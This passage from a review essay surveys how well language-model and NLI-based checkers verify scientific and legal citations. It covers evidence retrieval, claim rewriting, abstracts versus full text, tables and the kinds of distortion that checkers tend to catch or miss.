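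For citations that were relevant but wrong, F1 rose only from 0.43 to 0.52, so the model still misjudged many of them even when given the right sentences. Sarol and colleagues also found that the model was right on 63% of citations when the search found at least one marked sentence, and on 51% when it found none. This comparison is loose too, since a citation whose evidence is easy to find may also be easy to judge.

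GPT-4 scored only 0.09 on inaccurate citations because it was too lenient, not because the search missed evidence, at least with the prompt that Sarol and colleagues used in February 2024. It received only five sentences, but MultiVerS scored 0.43 with the same number. Missing evidence should also make a judge reject too many citations, whereas GPT-4 passed 90% of the accurate ones and caught only a few of the inaccurate ones.

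### The whole article or five sentences

If a search misses half the evidence, the obvious remedy is to skip the search and give the model the whole article. Sarol, Schneider and Kilicoglu, in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Detecting Citation Quotation Errors in Biomedical Literature*, which they presented at the 2025 Peer Review Congress, tested this on the same corpus. In one approach, the prompt contained the citation, its paragraph and the full cited article. The other approach imitated a human reviewer:

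1. Extract the sentence that contains the citation.
2. Retrieve the 50 most relevant sentences from the cited article, rerank them and keep the top five.
3. Ask the model whether those five sentences support the citation.

Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro did best of the four models tested. It found 55 of 220 erroneous citations (25%) when given the whole article and 113 (51%) with the three-step procedure, but its overall accuracy was 69% both times. If accuracy means the share of citations correctly classified as right or wrong, then while catching 58 more errors, the model must also have wrongly flagged about 58 more correct citations.

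So the three-step procedure made the model stricter but not more accurate, probably because a long article nearly always contains some sentence that resembles the claim. A lenient model with the full text can therefore accept almost any claim. Five sentences include fewer of these similar sentences, but they also omit more of the real support.

The researchers preferred the stricter procedure and used it to survey 2,898 more citations, and it flagged 34% of them. That choice makes sense if a person will check the flags, but less so if the flags will be used as a count of errors.

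### Rewriting the claim before the search

In the three-step procedure, as in the earlier experiment, the checker works from the citing sentence as its author wrote it. He and colleagues argue that these raw sentences make poor search queries, for three reasons:

- Scope mismatch: the sentence contains material that this particular citation is not meant to support.
- Perspective mismatch: the citing author describes the finding from a different standpoint than the source does.
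- Proposition entanglement: the sentence makes several assertions at once, and the search may find evidence for only some of them.

The same features can mislead the judge after the search. Zhang and Abernethy found this with GPT-4 Turbo in their South China case and in another, where a statement said that early chemists had coupled certain reagents "in the presence of transition metal catalysts such as copper". The cited article used palladium, which is also a transition metal. The human label was "fully substantiated", but GPT-4 Turbo marked the citation down because the source did not mention copper, which was the citing author's own example.

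He and colleagues have GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrite each claim in three steps. Consider this invented sentence, in which A and B are citation markers and A points to the article on drug X:

"In Ruiz and Cho's study of 212 adults with mild asthma, participants woke less often at night after 12 weeks on drug X (A). The drug costs less than a steroid inhaler (B) and may suit family practices."

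To check citation A, the program would rewrite it roughly like this:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Scope delimitation: keep only what A is meant to support | Adults with mild asthma, 212 of whom took part in the study by Ruiz and Cho, woke less often at night after 12 weeks on drug X. |
| Perspective alignment: make the cited study the subject | The study, in which 212 adults with mild asthma took part, found that they woke less often at night after 12 weeks on drug X. |
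| Proposition consolidation: join the assertions with "and" | The study included 212 adults with mild asthma and found that they woke less often at night after 12 weeks on drug X. |

For citation B, the result would be "The study found that drug X costs less than a steroid inhaler." Neither result includes the remark about family practices, because it is the author's own opinion.

Scope delimitation can hide errors from a citation check. It is meant to separate out whatever the citing author added, and He and colleagues list generalisations among such additions. In the widened claim about drug X, the error is the generalisation from mild asthma to all asthma, so the citation would pass if the program trimmed that generalisation away.

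After the rewriting, GPT-5-mini receives every sentence of the cited article and returns up to ten that are relevant to the claim. A matching program then replaces each returned sentence with the exact sentence from the source, because a language model sometimes paraphrases or shortens what it copies. Fewer than 0.1% of the returned sentences had no match, and the program discarded those.

### What better evidence was worth

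He and colleagues tested every combination of three kinds of claim and six kinds of evidence. The claims were raw, rewritten by GPT-5-mini or rewritten by people. The evidence was the abstract, the sentences that people had marked, or the results of one of four searches. The searches used either BM25 with a reranker or GPT-5-mini, with either the raw or the rewritten claim as the query. They ran all 18 combinations on 18 classifiers, nine of them smaller models fine-tuned on the corpus and nine of them large language models given only a prompt.

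The table shows the average results of the fine-tuned models for each kind of evidence:

| Evidence | Share of marked sentences found | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | Not given | 0.444 |
| BM25 search, raw claim | 38% | 0.425 |
| BM25 search, rewritten claim | 45% | 0.430 |
| GPT-5-mini search, raw claim | 50% | 0.439 |
| GPT-5-mini search, rewritten claim | 64% | 0.551 |
| Marked by people | All | 0.550 |

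Finding 50% of the marked sentences instead of 38% made no clear difference, but at 64% the classifiers did as well as they did with human-marked evidence. He and colleagues suggest that evidence helps only once it is good enough, though they add that four searches are too few to show where that threshold lies. Missing a third of the marked sentences did no harm because the annotators had marked far more sentences per claim than Sarol's had, with some redundancy, so one missing sentence rarely mattered.

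To measure the benefit of rewriting, He and colleagues compared each classifier's best macro-F1 with and without it. The average gain was 0.12 for the fine-tuned models and 0.10 for the large language models. (They report these gains as 12% and 10%, but the figures are differences in F1, not percentage improvements.) All 18 classifiers improved, by 0.02 to 0.18.

The comparison slightly favors rewriting, because it compares the best of seven automated combinations with rewriting to the best of only three without, on the same 144 test citations. But luck can't explain much of the gain, since the GPT-5-mini search with the rewritten claim supplied the best automated evidence for all 18 classifiers.

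Rewriting claims helped mainly by improving the search for supporting passages. When the fine-tuned models judged the rewritten claim instead of the raw one, their average macro-F1 rose by only 0.02. The large language models showed no significant difference, perhaps because they can identify which part of a sentence a citation covers without the rewrite.

GPT-5-mini and the smaller GPT-5-nano both reached a macro-F1 of 0.69, the best fully automated result. With claims and evidence prepared by people, they scored 0.75 and 0.72, respectively. GPT-5-mini may have had an advantage as a classifier because it had also rewritten the claims and chosen the evidence. The whole process costs about 1.2 cents per citation, mostly for the search, because the model has to process the full article. He and colleagues tested it only on library and information science, and other fields may cite differently.

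### Abstracts and full papers

Finding evidence in an abstract is much easier than finding it in a full paper. Mocan and colleagues counted how often RefVerifier's top three passages included the annotated evidence. With a recent OpenAI model doing the search, they did so for 98% of 64 claims checked against abstracts, but for 68% of 65 citations from Sarol's corpus checked against full papers. An earlier version without a reranker had the right passage in its top ten for 75% of those citations but in its top three for only 52%, so it often found the evidence but ranked it too low.

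These misses affected the verdicts. On 100 citations from the same corpus, the same OpenAI model was right on 72% to 73% with the dataset's own passages, depending on how much reasoning it did. With RefVerifier's top three passages instead, it was right on 59% to 64%. Retrieval therefore lowered its accuracy by 9 to 13 points, while imperfect judgement or imperfect labels accounted for the roughly 27 points of error that remained even with the dataset's passages.

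One might conclude that checkers should stick to abstracts. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Interpretability Analysis of Quotation Errors by Large Language Models*, seem at first to support this. They used 222 citations from the audit by Smith and Cumberledge, fine-tuned two small language models on them, and prompted a larger one, Qwen-Plus. The figures are macro-F1 in percent:

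| Text from the source | Qwen 7B, fine-tuned | DeepSeek 8B, fine-tuned | Qwen-Plus, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 47.5 | 48.1 | 35.9 |
| Abstract and ten sentences resembling it | 50.7 | 44.9 | 38.1 |
| Ten sentences resembling the citing sentence | 45.2 | 42.2 | 38.1 |
| Whole paper | Not tested | Not tested | 35.1 |

The highest score came from the abstract plus sentences that resemble it. This is surprising because such sentences mostly repeat the abstract and have nothing to do with the particular claim. But the DeepSeek model did best with the abstract alone, so the best input differed even between the two fine-tuned models.

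The F1 scores for each class weaken the finding further. On wrong citations, the Qwen 7B model scored 23.7 with the sentences that resembled the abstract and 24.7 with those that resembled the claim. Nearly all of its advantage in the table comes from the audit's "impossible to substantiate" grade, which covers only about 30 citations. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about which text is best for catching a misreported source.

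In *DeepSciVerify*, Sadeghi, Khajavi and colleagues (2026) tested a program that checks the abstract first and searches the full text only if the abstract doesn't settle the claim. Their test data came from SCitance, a set of citing sentences paired with abstracts, in which a language model had negated some of the sentences to create contradictions. The program settled 67% of the claims from the abstract and reached a micro-F1 of 86.7 overall, against 82.2 for the best model that used only abstracts. With 91 test claims, that lead amounts to about four claims.

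The choice of models mattered as much as the extra text. When GPT-4 was used for both stages, adding the full text lowered the score slightly, from 82.2 to 81.3. The winning version used GPT-5.4 for the abstracts and GPT-4 for the passages. GPT-5.4 was cautious and labeled 33% of supported claims undecidable from the abstract. That is a serious fault in a final verdict, but it is useful in a first stage that decides when to read beyond the abstract.

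### Why the results pull in different directions

Some of the disagreement comes from the labels. The annotators of SciFact, a set of scientific claims from which SCitance was made, judged claims against abstracts. If a program finds support that appears only in the full text, its verdict will be marked wrong even though it may be right about the paper. Huang and colleagues also tested their Qwen model on SciFact, where adding full-text sentences lowered macro-F1 from 87.4 to 86.5, and they attribute the drop to the abstract-based labels. Smith and Cumberledge, by contrast, graded citations against whole articles.

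More text can also make a model more likely to accept citations, and whether this improves its score depends on how strict it was before. In Zhang and Abernethy's tests, GPT-4o correctly labelled only 14% of the fully substantiated citations when it had the title and abstract. With the PDF attached, it correctly labelled 59% of them, while its accuracy on unsubstantiated ones fell from 92% to 84%. Overall accuracy rose from 50% to 68% because GPT-4o had been far too strict. Gemini 1.5 Pro was already too lenient with whole articles, and giving it less text helped it find errors.

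Search quality probably explains much of the rest. In He and colleagues' experiment, the abstract did about as well as any of the three weaker searches of the full paper, and only the strongest search beat it. Researchers who use a weak search will therefore tend to find that full text adds little. This fits the results of Huang and colleagues, who chose sentences by simple similarity.

Retrieval figures from different studies are also hard to compare. For 68% of citations, the three passages RefVerifier retrieved contained at least some of the evidence. In Sarol's experiment, 53% of all the sentences marked as evidence appeared among the top 20 results. A search that finds only part of the evidence for each citation can score well on the first measure and badly on the second.

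The abstract is still not a safe substitute for the paper. Haan points out that abstracts rarely include experimental conditions, limits on the study population, statistical details or stated limitations. An auditor needs these details to recognise a distortion. The abstract is usually enough to check a claim about a paper's main finding, and if it contradicts the claim, the checker has good reason to flag the citation. But if the abstract doesn't address the claim, the checker has to read further into the paper before calling the claim unsupported.

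### Sources that are cut short

Some programs shorten the source before searching it, which can discard the evidence. Faujdar and Kadvani (2026), in *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?*, tested an NLI detector on summaries from the HaluEval benchmark. At first they gave it only the first 800 characters of each source, less than a quarter of the typical length of about 3,500. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen bad summary a higher error score than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

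| Text given to the detector | AUC |
|---|---|
| First 400 characters | 0.507 |
| First 800 characters | 0.567 |
| First 1,600 characters | 0.629 |
| First 3,200 characters | 0.577 |
| Whole source, in chunks | 0.683 |

Doubling the text from 800 to 1,600 characters helped, but doubling it again made the detector worse. The model's configuration allows 512 tokens, or word pieces, and 3,200 characters came to about 629. The model still returned scores, with no error message to warn the user. Cutting the source into chunks worked best, but it took about twenty times as many runs of the model.

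An 800-character limit would cut off most abstracts, so a detector with that limit could flag a sound citation because the evidence comes later in the paper. Anyone using a groundedness detector on papers should check how it handles long inputs before trusting its flags.

A paywall can have the same effect. RefVerifier found a full-text PDF for 57.6% of 992 references. The rate ranged from 86% in computer science and physics to 35% in biomedicine, the field with the most citation audits. More than half of the papers it could not find had no free copy anywhere. Reviewers who tried the program reported that it sometimes retrieved only the freely visible first pages of a paywalled paper, then returned "Not Supported" without warning them that the rest was missing. Only 93% of the PDFs it downloaded matched the cited work.

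### Tables, figures and supplements

Even the full text of a paper may lack the evidence, because scientists put many of their results in tables and figures. Sarol's corpus leaves out citations that depend on tables or figures, so experiments on it can't show how well a checker would handle those citations.

Text search works poorly on tables because a number in a cell means little by itself. Suppose the article on drug X has a table with the entry 1.3. To use it, a checker has to know that the row is for night wakings per week, the column is for patients on the drug, and the table covers week 12. *SciLens* (Wang, 2026) describes a program that links each part of a claim to specific rows, columns, cells and calculations. For a figure, it checks the panels, axes, legends and trends. The program accepts a claim only if the evidence supports every central part.

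Wang tested the program on the dataset from *SciClaimEval* (Ho, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which contains 1,664 examples from 180 papers in medicine and two branches of computer science. Ho and colleagues kept each claim as published and altered the table or figure so that it no longer supported the claim, rather than inventing false claims. Wang's program reached a macro-F1 of 79.2% on the development portion of the dataset. All 11 models that Ho and colleagues tested had difficulty with figures, and the best performed well below people.

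Ho, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a later competition on this dataset in *Overview of the NTCIR-19 SciClaimEval Task*. The best systems got 98.1% of the pairs right, where each pair is an original table or figure and its altered version. All six top systems used the pairing, which helps a great deal when one version supports the claim and the other does not. The best system that judged each version separately scored 73.8%, 24.3 points lower. A citation checker has only the published version, so the lower score is the relevant one.

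*Format Matters* (2025) compared models on tables and charts that contained the same information and found that changing the format caused difficulties for the models but not for people. An author who cites a bar chart may therefore get a different verdict from one who cites the same numbers in a table.

Supplements are even harder to search, and Sarol and colleagues expect the lack of a standard format to be an obstacle. If a study's weekly counts of night wakings are in a supplementary spreadsheet that the checker never opened, a flag on a claim about them shows only that the counts are not in the article's text.

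## Judging the passage: which distortions are caught and which are missed

Once the search has found the sentence about adults with mild asthma, the checker still has to detect that the citing author wrote "patients with asthma". Some kinds of error are easy to detect at this stage, but checkers miss others about half the time. Researchers have measured detection rates by error type mainly for LLM judges, and there is less evidence on NLI models.

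### Nine kinds of error in VeriCite

VeriCite, the dataset from *How Are Citations Wrong?*, pairs each of its 1,453 citations with an evidence passage, so a wrong verdict can't be due to poor retrieval. Of these, 504 are correct, and researchers constructed most of the errors in the rest. For one part of the dataset, they took questions and answers about language-processing papers, turned each answer into a correct citing sentence, and then distorted the sentence. For the other part, they labelled citations from an earlier dataset that already contained distorted ones.

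Eight large language models received each citing sentence, its passage and the definitions of ten labels, and chose one label. The table gives their F1 scores in thinking mode, in which a model reasons in writing before it answers:

| Label | What is wrong | Citations | F1, lowest to highest | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Evidence | The passage has nothing that supports the claim | 431 | 0.92–0.99 | 0.96 |
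| Correct | Nothing | 504 | 0.78–0.86 | 0.82 |
| Numeric Error | A different number | 85 | 0.73–0.87 | 0.81 |
| Opposite | The finding points the other way | 92 | 0.62–0.75 | 0.68 |
| Tortured Phrase | An odd substitute for a standard term | 47 | 0.26–0.82 | 0.52 |
| Entity Error | A different name or other specific detail | 116 | 0.39–0.55 | 0.49 |
| Over-Generalization | A specific finding becomes a broad one | 74 | 0.28–0.53 | 0.41 |
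| Over-Specific | A general finding becomes a narrow one | 61 | 0.17–0.52 | 0.37 |
| Partial Evidence | The passage supports only part of the claim | 25 | 0.19–0.43 | 0.31 |
| Other | None of the above fits | 18 | 0.00–0.06 | 0.01 |

The models almost always recognised irrelevant passages and did fairly well with numbers. Apart from the catch-all label, they did worst on claims that change the scope of a finding or go partly beyond it. Auditors often classify these as minor errors.

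Thinking mode helped most with errors of scope. It raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score from 0.03 to 0.39 on over-generalised claims and from 0.03 to 0.40 on over-specific ones. Averaged over the seven models that could run with and without it, thinking added 13 points to macro-F1 across the ten labels. The exception was Claude Sonnet 5.5, which did slightly worse with thinking on, and a second run gave the same result.

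Some of the low scores reflect a difference of standards. One altered sentence had "device learning" where the source had "machine learning". Qwen-3.6-Plus identified the change as a minor typo and labelled the citation correct. In another case, the source gave 1,593 annotations for a new dataset and 1,315 for an old one, and the citing sentence gave the increase as 300. Claude Sonnet 5.5 calculated the difference as 278 and accepted 300 as a reasonable approximation. Many human auditors would call both errors trivial or not count them as errors.

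### Naming an error and flagging it

A model that labels an over-generalised claim "Partial Evidence" loses marks in that table even though it has flagged the citation. Because the flag is what matters for many purposes, *How Are Citations Wrong?* also merges the nine error labels into one. On this simpler task, the models' macro-F1 in thinking mode ranges from 0.92 to 0.97. Flagging bad citations therefore looks nearly solved, with only naming the error still hard.

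I wouldn't rely on the published merged macro-F1 scores of 0.92 to 0.97. Merging the error labels doesn't change which citations a model calls correct, so the F1 for "Correct" should stay between 0.78 and 0.86. The merged macro-F1 is the average of that score and the F1 for errors, which can't exceed 1, so the best model could reach at most (0.86 + 1) / 2 = 0.93, and the weakest 0.89. The published merged scores can't come from the same predictions as the scores for each label, so at least one set contains a mistake.

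Even if the 0.93 is genuine, the model could still miss whole types of error, because irrelevant passages make up 45% of VeriCite's errors. A model that passed all 74 over-generalised claims and all 25 partly supported ones, but got every other verdict right, would have a merged macro-F1 of 0.93.

The low scores for rare labels can mislead in the other direction, by making a model seem to miss more errors than it does. A model that correctly labelled 20 of the 25 partly supported claims, but also gave that label to 60 other citations, would have an F1 of only 0.38.

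To tell the two failures apart, we need to know which label a model gave to each kind of error. Bai, Si and colleagues (2026), in *InFi-Check*, published these counts for a test with 519 short texts about news and encyclopedia articles. They had language models write accurate texts and then insert one error of a chosen type into some of them. GPT-4o did as follows after seeing one worked example:

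| Inserted error | Texts | Named correctly | Flagged under another name | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed relation or action | 85 | 72 | 10 | 3 |
| Wrong or blurred name | 21 | 13 | 4 | 3 |
| Changed circumstance, such as a time or number | 29 | 13 | 15 | 0 |
| Wrong person or thing behind a pronoun or action | 64 | 48 | 11 | 4 |
| Reversed order or cause of two events | 30 | 0 | 12 | 18 |
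| Added detail from outside the source | 38 | 36 | 2 | 0 |

(Three rows add up to one less than their total, presumably because one answer in each was unreadable.)

GPT-4o correctly labeled fewer than half of the changed circumstances but passed none of them. It did miss many reversed links, labeling none correctly and passing 18 of 30. DeepSeek-V3.2 and OpenAI's o3 did little better, passing 15 and 11. A text with a reversed link still contains the right people, events and details. If the article on drug X reported that patients slept better after starting the drug, a reversed version would say they started it after their sleep improved.

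### A source on the right topic

Verma's test of legal citations shows the same weakness more clearly. Verma altered real citations in three ways and gave each model the citing passage along with the text it now pointed to. If the citation named a page, the model received only that page. These are the shares of altered citations that 14 model configurations flagged:

| Alteration | Court opinions | Legal briefs |
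|---|---|---|
| A case from an unrelated document | 95–100% | 93–100% |
| Another case cited in the same document | 74–93% | Not tested |
| Another page of the same case | 37–61% | 52–83% |
| None (false positives) | 4–44% | 5–52% |

The closer the wrong text is to the right topic, the more often the models accept it. In one example, a court cites a 1993 decision about Donald Trump's Taj Mahal casino for the principle that statements must be read in context. Verma changed the page number from 364 to 371, which is about competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and supported its verdict with a quotation that isn't on the page.

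GPT-5 gave this kind of explanation, that the page "expressly states" something it does not contain, for about two-thirds of the wrong pages it accepted. Most of the altered citations included a word-for-word quotation. When GPT-5 accepted one of those, the quoted words were missing from the page 92% of the time, which a simple text search would have caught. GPT-5 may have memorized some of the wording from other pages of a well-known case. If so, the claim would be true of the decision but not grounded in the page.

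The recall figures may be a little low, because a neighbouring page sometimes supports the claim by chance. They also depend on how readily a model flags citations in general. GPT-4o caught the largest share of wrong pages in court opinions, 61%, but also flagged 35% of the sound citations. Claude Opus 4.6 caught 37% of the wrong pages and flagged only 4% of the sound citations.

Verma then tried a stricter prompt, instructing the model to look for the quoted words, ignore similarity of topic, and not write "expressly states" without wording to support it. On court opinions, this raised recall for wrong pages by 10 to 28 points and the false positive rate by 1 to 25. Verma concludes that the prompt made the models more sceptical but not more selective. That seems too harsh, since recall rose by more than the false positive rate in 13 of the 14 configurations. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 15 points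 of recall for one point of false positives. Still, where wrong citations are rare, even a small rise in the false positive rate can add many false alarms.

The scientific equivalent is what He and colleagues call a peripheral source, which is on the right topic but lacks the claimed finding. Much of Sarol and colleagues' NOT_SUBSTANTIATE class probably consists of citations to such sources. Suppose an author cites the asthma article for the claim that drug X was associated with fewer hospital admissions in adults with mild asthma. The article matches the claim on the drug, the patients and the type of finding, but it doesn't report hospital admissions. Verma's results suggest that an LLM judge could pass many such citations, though the rate may differ because scientific claims are usually more explicit than legal principles.

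VeriCite's near-perfect scores for "No Evidence" don't contradict this. One of its two source datasets has a separate class for unrelated citations, and many of the 431 cases probably come from that class. *How Are Citations Wrong?* gives a real example of this label, a study of moth pheromones listed as a reference for organic materials in electronics. An error in the system that resolves article identifiers had attached the study to thousands of unrelated papers. Catching a mismatch like this is similar to catching the claim about dust mites.

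### How the other distortions get through

A widened population is hard to spot because everything in the claim has a counterpart in the source. The claim about "patients with asthma" is wrong only because it omits "adults" and "mild". Citing authors often omit details, usually rightly. The faithful claim omits the number of patients, and no auditor counts that as an error. A checker therefore has to distinguish the omissions that matter, which in this case requires some knowledge of how children or people with severe asthma might respond differently.

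*Grounding Fallacies Misrepresenting Scientific Publications in Evidence* (Glockner, Hou and colleagues, 2024) studies extreme cases of this. It links 114 misleading arguments about health to passages in the real studies behind them. One false claim is that hydroxychloroquine cures COVID-19. The study behind it, from 2005, found that a related drug, chloroquine, reduced infection with the earlier SARS virus in laboratory cells. To reach the claim from that finding, a reader has to add a hidden premise, for example that the result carries over to people because human bodies are made of cells. Glockner and colleagues call this a fallacy of composition. The passage mentions the cells but doesn't warn against this inference, so the reader has to realise that the result may not apply to people. They report that such passages can mislead language models into accepting false claims.

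Turning an association into a cause takes even less, a single verb. Wührl, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings*, looked for this and three other changes in 800 pairs of findings. Each pair consisted of a finding from a paper and a report of it in the news or on Twitter. The table shows how often the report went further than the paper:

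| Dimension | Change | News | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causality | A correlation, or no relation, becomes a cause | 14% | 12% |
| Certainty | The finding sounds more certain | 33% | 33% |
| Generality | The finding sounds more general | 43% | 67% |
| Sensationalism | The wording is clearly more sensational | 40% | 51% |

Scientists writing for other scientists presumably exaggerate less than this. The percentages may also be too high, since the annotators agreed so poorly (kappa was around 0.2) that two sentences with the same meaning could easily get different labels. But Wührl and colleagues chose pairs whose content matched closely, so a checker that looked only for similar content would have passed nearly all of them, including the distorted ones.

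Several changes often occur together. In one pair, the paper reports that fathers' conversations about weight were associated with dieting and unhealthy weight control in adolescents. In the news version, parents who talk to their kids about weight *could* cause eating disorders. The news version broadens fathers to parents and adolescents to kids, and turns a correlation into a cause, but "could" makes it sound less certain than the paper. A checker that scored only the overall strength of the claim might miss these changes because the "could" offsets them.

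Wührl and colleagues also trained small language models to recognise causality, certainty and generality. The best reached macro-F1 scores of roughly 0.5 to 0.6. Larger, prompted models scored at most 0.46, but these were open models from 2023 and early 2024, so that result is out of date. In the asthma example, the checker has to treat "reduced" and "was associated with" as different claims, though many writers use them interchangeably. It may also need to know how the study was done. If the article describes a randomised trial, "reduced" could be a fair reading even though the passage is more cautious.

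A dropped hedge works in a similar way. Suppose the article's discussion had ended with "drug X may help with daytime tiredness", and an author cited it for "drug X helps with daytime tiredness". Every content word would match. The closest test comes from Bai and colleagues, who changed "the company forecast growth" to "the company grew". This change belongs to the group of changed relations and actions, of which GPT-4o passed only 3 in 85. But turning a forecast into an event is a blunter change than dropping "may", and most of that group may have been other kinds of change.

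Many scientists can mistake a description for a recommendation. In 2011, researchers published a survey of 220 papers that had used focus groups. The number of groups per study ranged from 1 to 96, with a median of 5, and the researchers recommended no particular number. Years later, another paper reported holding three focus groups, "a number recommended in recently published studies", and cited the survey. *How Are Citations Wrong?* recounts that the survey researchers checked 205 articles that cited them and found this misreading in 50.7%.

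VeriCite labels the case Over-Specific, but that label fits poorly because the citing authors turned a description into a recommendation. None of the benchmarks has a label for that. A model that looks for matching facts will find that the survey, the focus groups and the numbers all match. In the asthma example, the equivalent error would be citing the article for "adults with mild asthma should take drug X". An auditor would reject this at once if the article makes no recommendation, but it is not known how well any detector handles such claims.

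Changed numbers are easier to catch because a checker can compare the two figures. One of Sarol and colleagues' natural examples gives 32% of patients lost to follow-up where the source has 23%. The hard part is deciding how much difference to allow, since a checker should accept "about 200 adults" for 212 but reject "12 months" for "12 weeks".

How strictly a model draws that line depends heavily on its instructions. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) checked notes that AI programs had written from medical consultations. They gave one model the same 1,295 suspected errors under two instructions. It upheld 9.3% when told to refute every suspected error it defensibly could, and 79.0% under a lenient instruction. So a detector's recall for, say, rounded numbers depends partly on its prompt.

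The last distortion, one false part in a true sentence, is common in real papers. Sarol and colleagues found an author who linked high body mass index to coronary heart disease, stroke, diabetes and cancer, citing a study that didn't examine cancer. The two-part claim about drug X has the same structure. The models' F1 for "Partial Evidence" was very low, but GPT-4o flagged all 38 texts to which Bai and colleagues had added an outside detail, and only about 8% of the error-free texts. Their prompt made it go through the text sentence by sentence, which probably helped.

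Models can also be too strict about missing parts. One VeriCite citation mentions a dataset with "user questions". The passage describes data for training a program to recognise what users want, but doesn't use that phrase. The annotators considered the questions implied and called the citation correct, though borderline, but five of the eight models called it an error.

### Ranking the distortions

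Putting these results in order means comparing different texts, models and measures, so the ranking is rough. It runs from the errors that LLM judges catch most reliably to those they miss most:

| Error | How LLM judges do | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Source on another subject | Nearly always flag it | 93–100% of swapped legal cases flagged |
| Reversed finding or changed number | Usually flag it, unless the number is close | GPT-4o passed 3 of 85 changed relations and no changed circumstances |
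| Unsupported part in a true sentence | Usually flag it if they check part by part | GPT-4o flagged all 38 added details |
| Widened or narrowed scope | Probably miss it often | F1 of 0.17–0.53 in VeriCite, which includes misnamed errors |
| Right topic, but the claim is absent | Miss it about as often as they catch it | 37–61% of wrong pages flagged in court opinions, 52–83% in briefs |
| Reversed order or cause of events | May miss it more often than not | GPT-4o passed 18 of 30 |
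| Association turned into cause, dropped hedge, description turned into recommendation | Unknown, but probably often miss it | No separate figures for flagging |

I'm fairly confident about the top two rows. The order of the next four could easily change with a better test. The position of scope errors is especially uncertain because nobody has published how many of them the models flagged, under that name or any other. The errors in the last row are there because they change so little of the wording.

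### NLI models on the same errors

NLI models should have an advantage in catching distortions of scope and causal strength, since "some patients" doesn't entail "all patients". In practice, that depends on the sentence pairs they were trained on. SummaC, for example, improved with training on VitaminC's near-identical sentences.

In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) ran a plain NLI model on 1,800 clinical trial summaries written by three large language models. The trial record was the premise, and each summary sentence was a hypothesis. An annotator also graded 51 summaries from 1 (clearly unfaithful) to 3 (fully faithful) on six aspects, such as numerical accuracy and risk reporting.

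A summary's average NLI entailment score had a correlation of 0.30 with the annotator's overall grade. With so few summaries, the true value could be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.53. For unsupported claims, the aspect with the worst grades, the correlation was −0.06, so the score did not help identify which summaries made claims with no basis in the trial record.

A plausible sentence that the record neither supports nor contradicts is neutral by definition, so a working NLI model should give it a low entailment score. Williams explains that such a sentence can still get a normal score, but the set-up may be a better explanation. The average entailment score was only 0.16 to 0.25, depending on which language model had written the summaries, so most sentences scored low, good and bad alike. A trial record is also a long block of structured fields, very unlike the short sentences NLI models are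 trained on. And contradiction scores rose with better grades for balanced reporting, when they should have fallen, unless Williams reversed one of the scales.

Glockner and colleagues tested a model of the same family after training it on scientific fact-checking data. They first used it to find the passage on which a false health claim was based, ranking passages by the model's probability that each one supports the claim. This put a correct passage first 61% of the time, compared with 36% for random order, so the model often rated the misused passage as the best support available. They then had the model look for passages that undermine the claim, such as the one revealing that the study used cells. It did worse at this than a ranking by similarity to the claim.

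Neither study isolates quantifiers, numbers or causal verbs, so the ranking for LLM judges is only a loose guide to what an NLI model will miss.

### Planted errors and natural ones

Nearly all of these figures rest on errors that someone inserted on purpose. Bai and colleagues offer a way to see how much this matters, because they ran the same checkers on FRANK, a collection of news summaries in which people marked the mistakes that summarisation programs had made by themselves. The scores are balanced accuracy for a simple verdict of error or no error:

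| Checker | Inserted errors | Errors in FRANK |
|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck, seven-billion-parameter version | 68% | 71% |
| ClearCheck | 81% | 70% |
| FactCG | 88% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 77% |
| Bai and colleagues' model, Llama version | 94% | 79% |

The first three are specialised groundedness detectors. All the checkers except MiniCheck did 11 to 21 points worse on the natural errors. Noisier human labels could account for some of the drop, but another result also suggests that inserted errors are more clear-cut than natural ones. Bai and colleagues trained two models on errors of these same types, and the models named 87% and 89% of the inserted reversed links, where GPT-4o had named none. On FRANK, they named only 15% and 17%. That measure penalises the models for tending to name one error when a summary may contain two, but the gap is still very large.

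A smaller test gave a similar result. In *ScientistCrew*, Nguyen and Bagci (2026) built a team of AI agents that writes research papers. One agent, the auditor, compares each claim with the study's results. The researchers rewrote six claims to go beyond the evidence, for instance by extending a result from one dataset to two. The auditor flagged all six in each of three runs. Two people then read five finished papers and found five overstated sentences that nobody had planted, of which the auditor caught three.

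In a finished paper, the auditor missed a sentence about "simple classifiers", although the study had run only one such method, logistic regression. This is the same kind of error as the widened claim about asthma. In an earlier run, the auditor had passed a similar sentence about "a linear classifier" because it could link the sentence to a supported but narrower claim about logistic regression.

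To fix this, Nguyen and Bagci made the auditor write down what the study had *not* tested before it judged any sentences, then give a verdict on every sentence that used one of those broader terms or a word such as "all". On the same five papers, it caught four of the five overreaching sentences and flagged 21 of the 173 that people accepted, down from 24. A simple program that searched for the listed terms caught two and flagged 12. The idea is promising but not yet well supported, because Nguyen and Bagci wrote the rules after seeing which sentences the auditor had missed, and the improvement amounts to one sentence.

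It does fit what goes wrong in the other tests. For the article on drug X, the list might contain children, severe asthma, anything beyond 12 weeks, and cause and effect if the study wasn't a randomised trial. With that list, a checker can detect that "patients with asthma" includes two groups the study left out, instead of searching for a missing word. But the list has to come from the whole article, especially the methods section, because the passage that best matches the claim may mention none of these limits.

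## Errors that comparing a claim with its source cannot show

A checker that reads the whole article on drug X still compares only one claim with one source. Suppose a review of asthma drugs repeats the article's finding accurately, and an author cites the review for it. The review supports the claim, so even a perfect checker would pass the citation. Many auditors would record an error, because the author should have cited the original article.

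### Second-hand citations

Auditors object to second-hand citations because they make a claim harder to trace, fail to credit the original study and can repeat another paper's mistakes. A reader who only wants to know whether a claim has support may not care about the first two problems. A good review can even be a better source than the original study, because it compares that study with others. For such a reader, a detector that passes second-hand citations does no harm.

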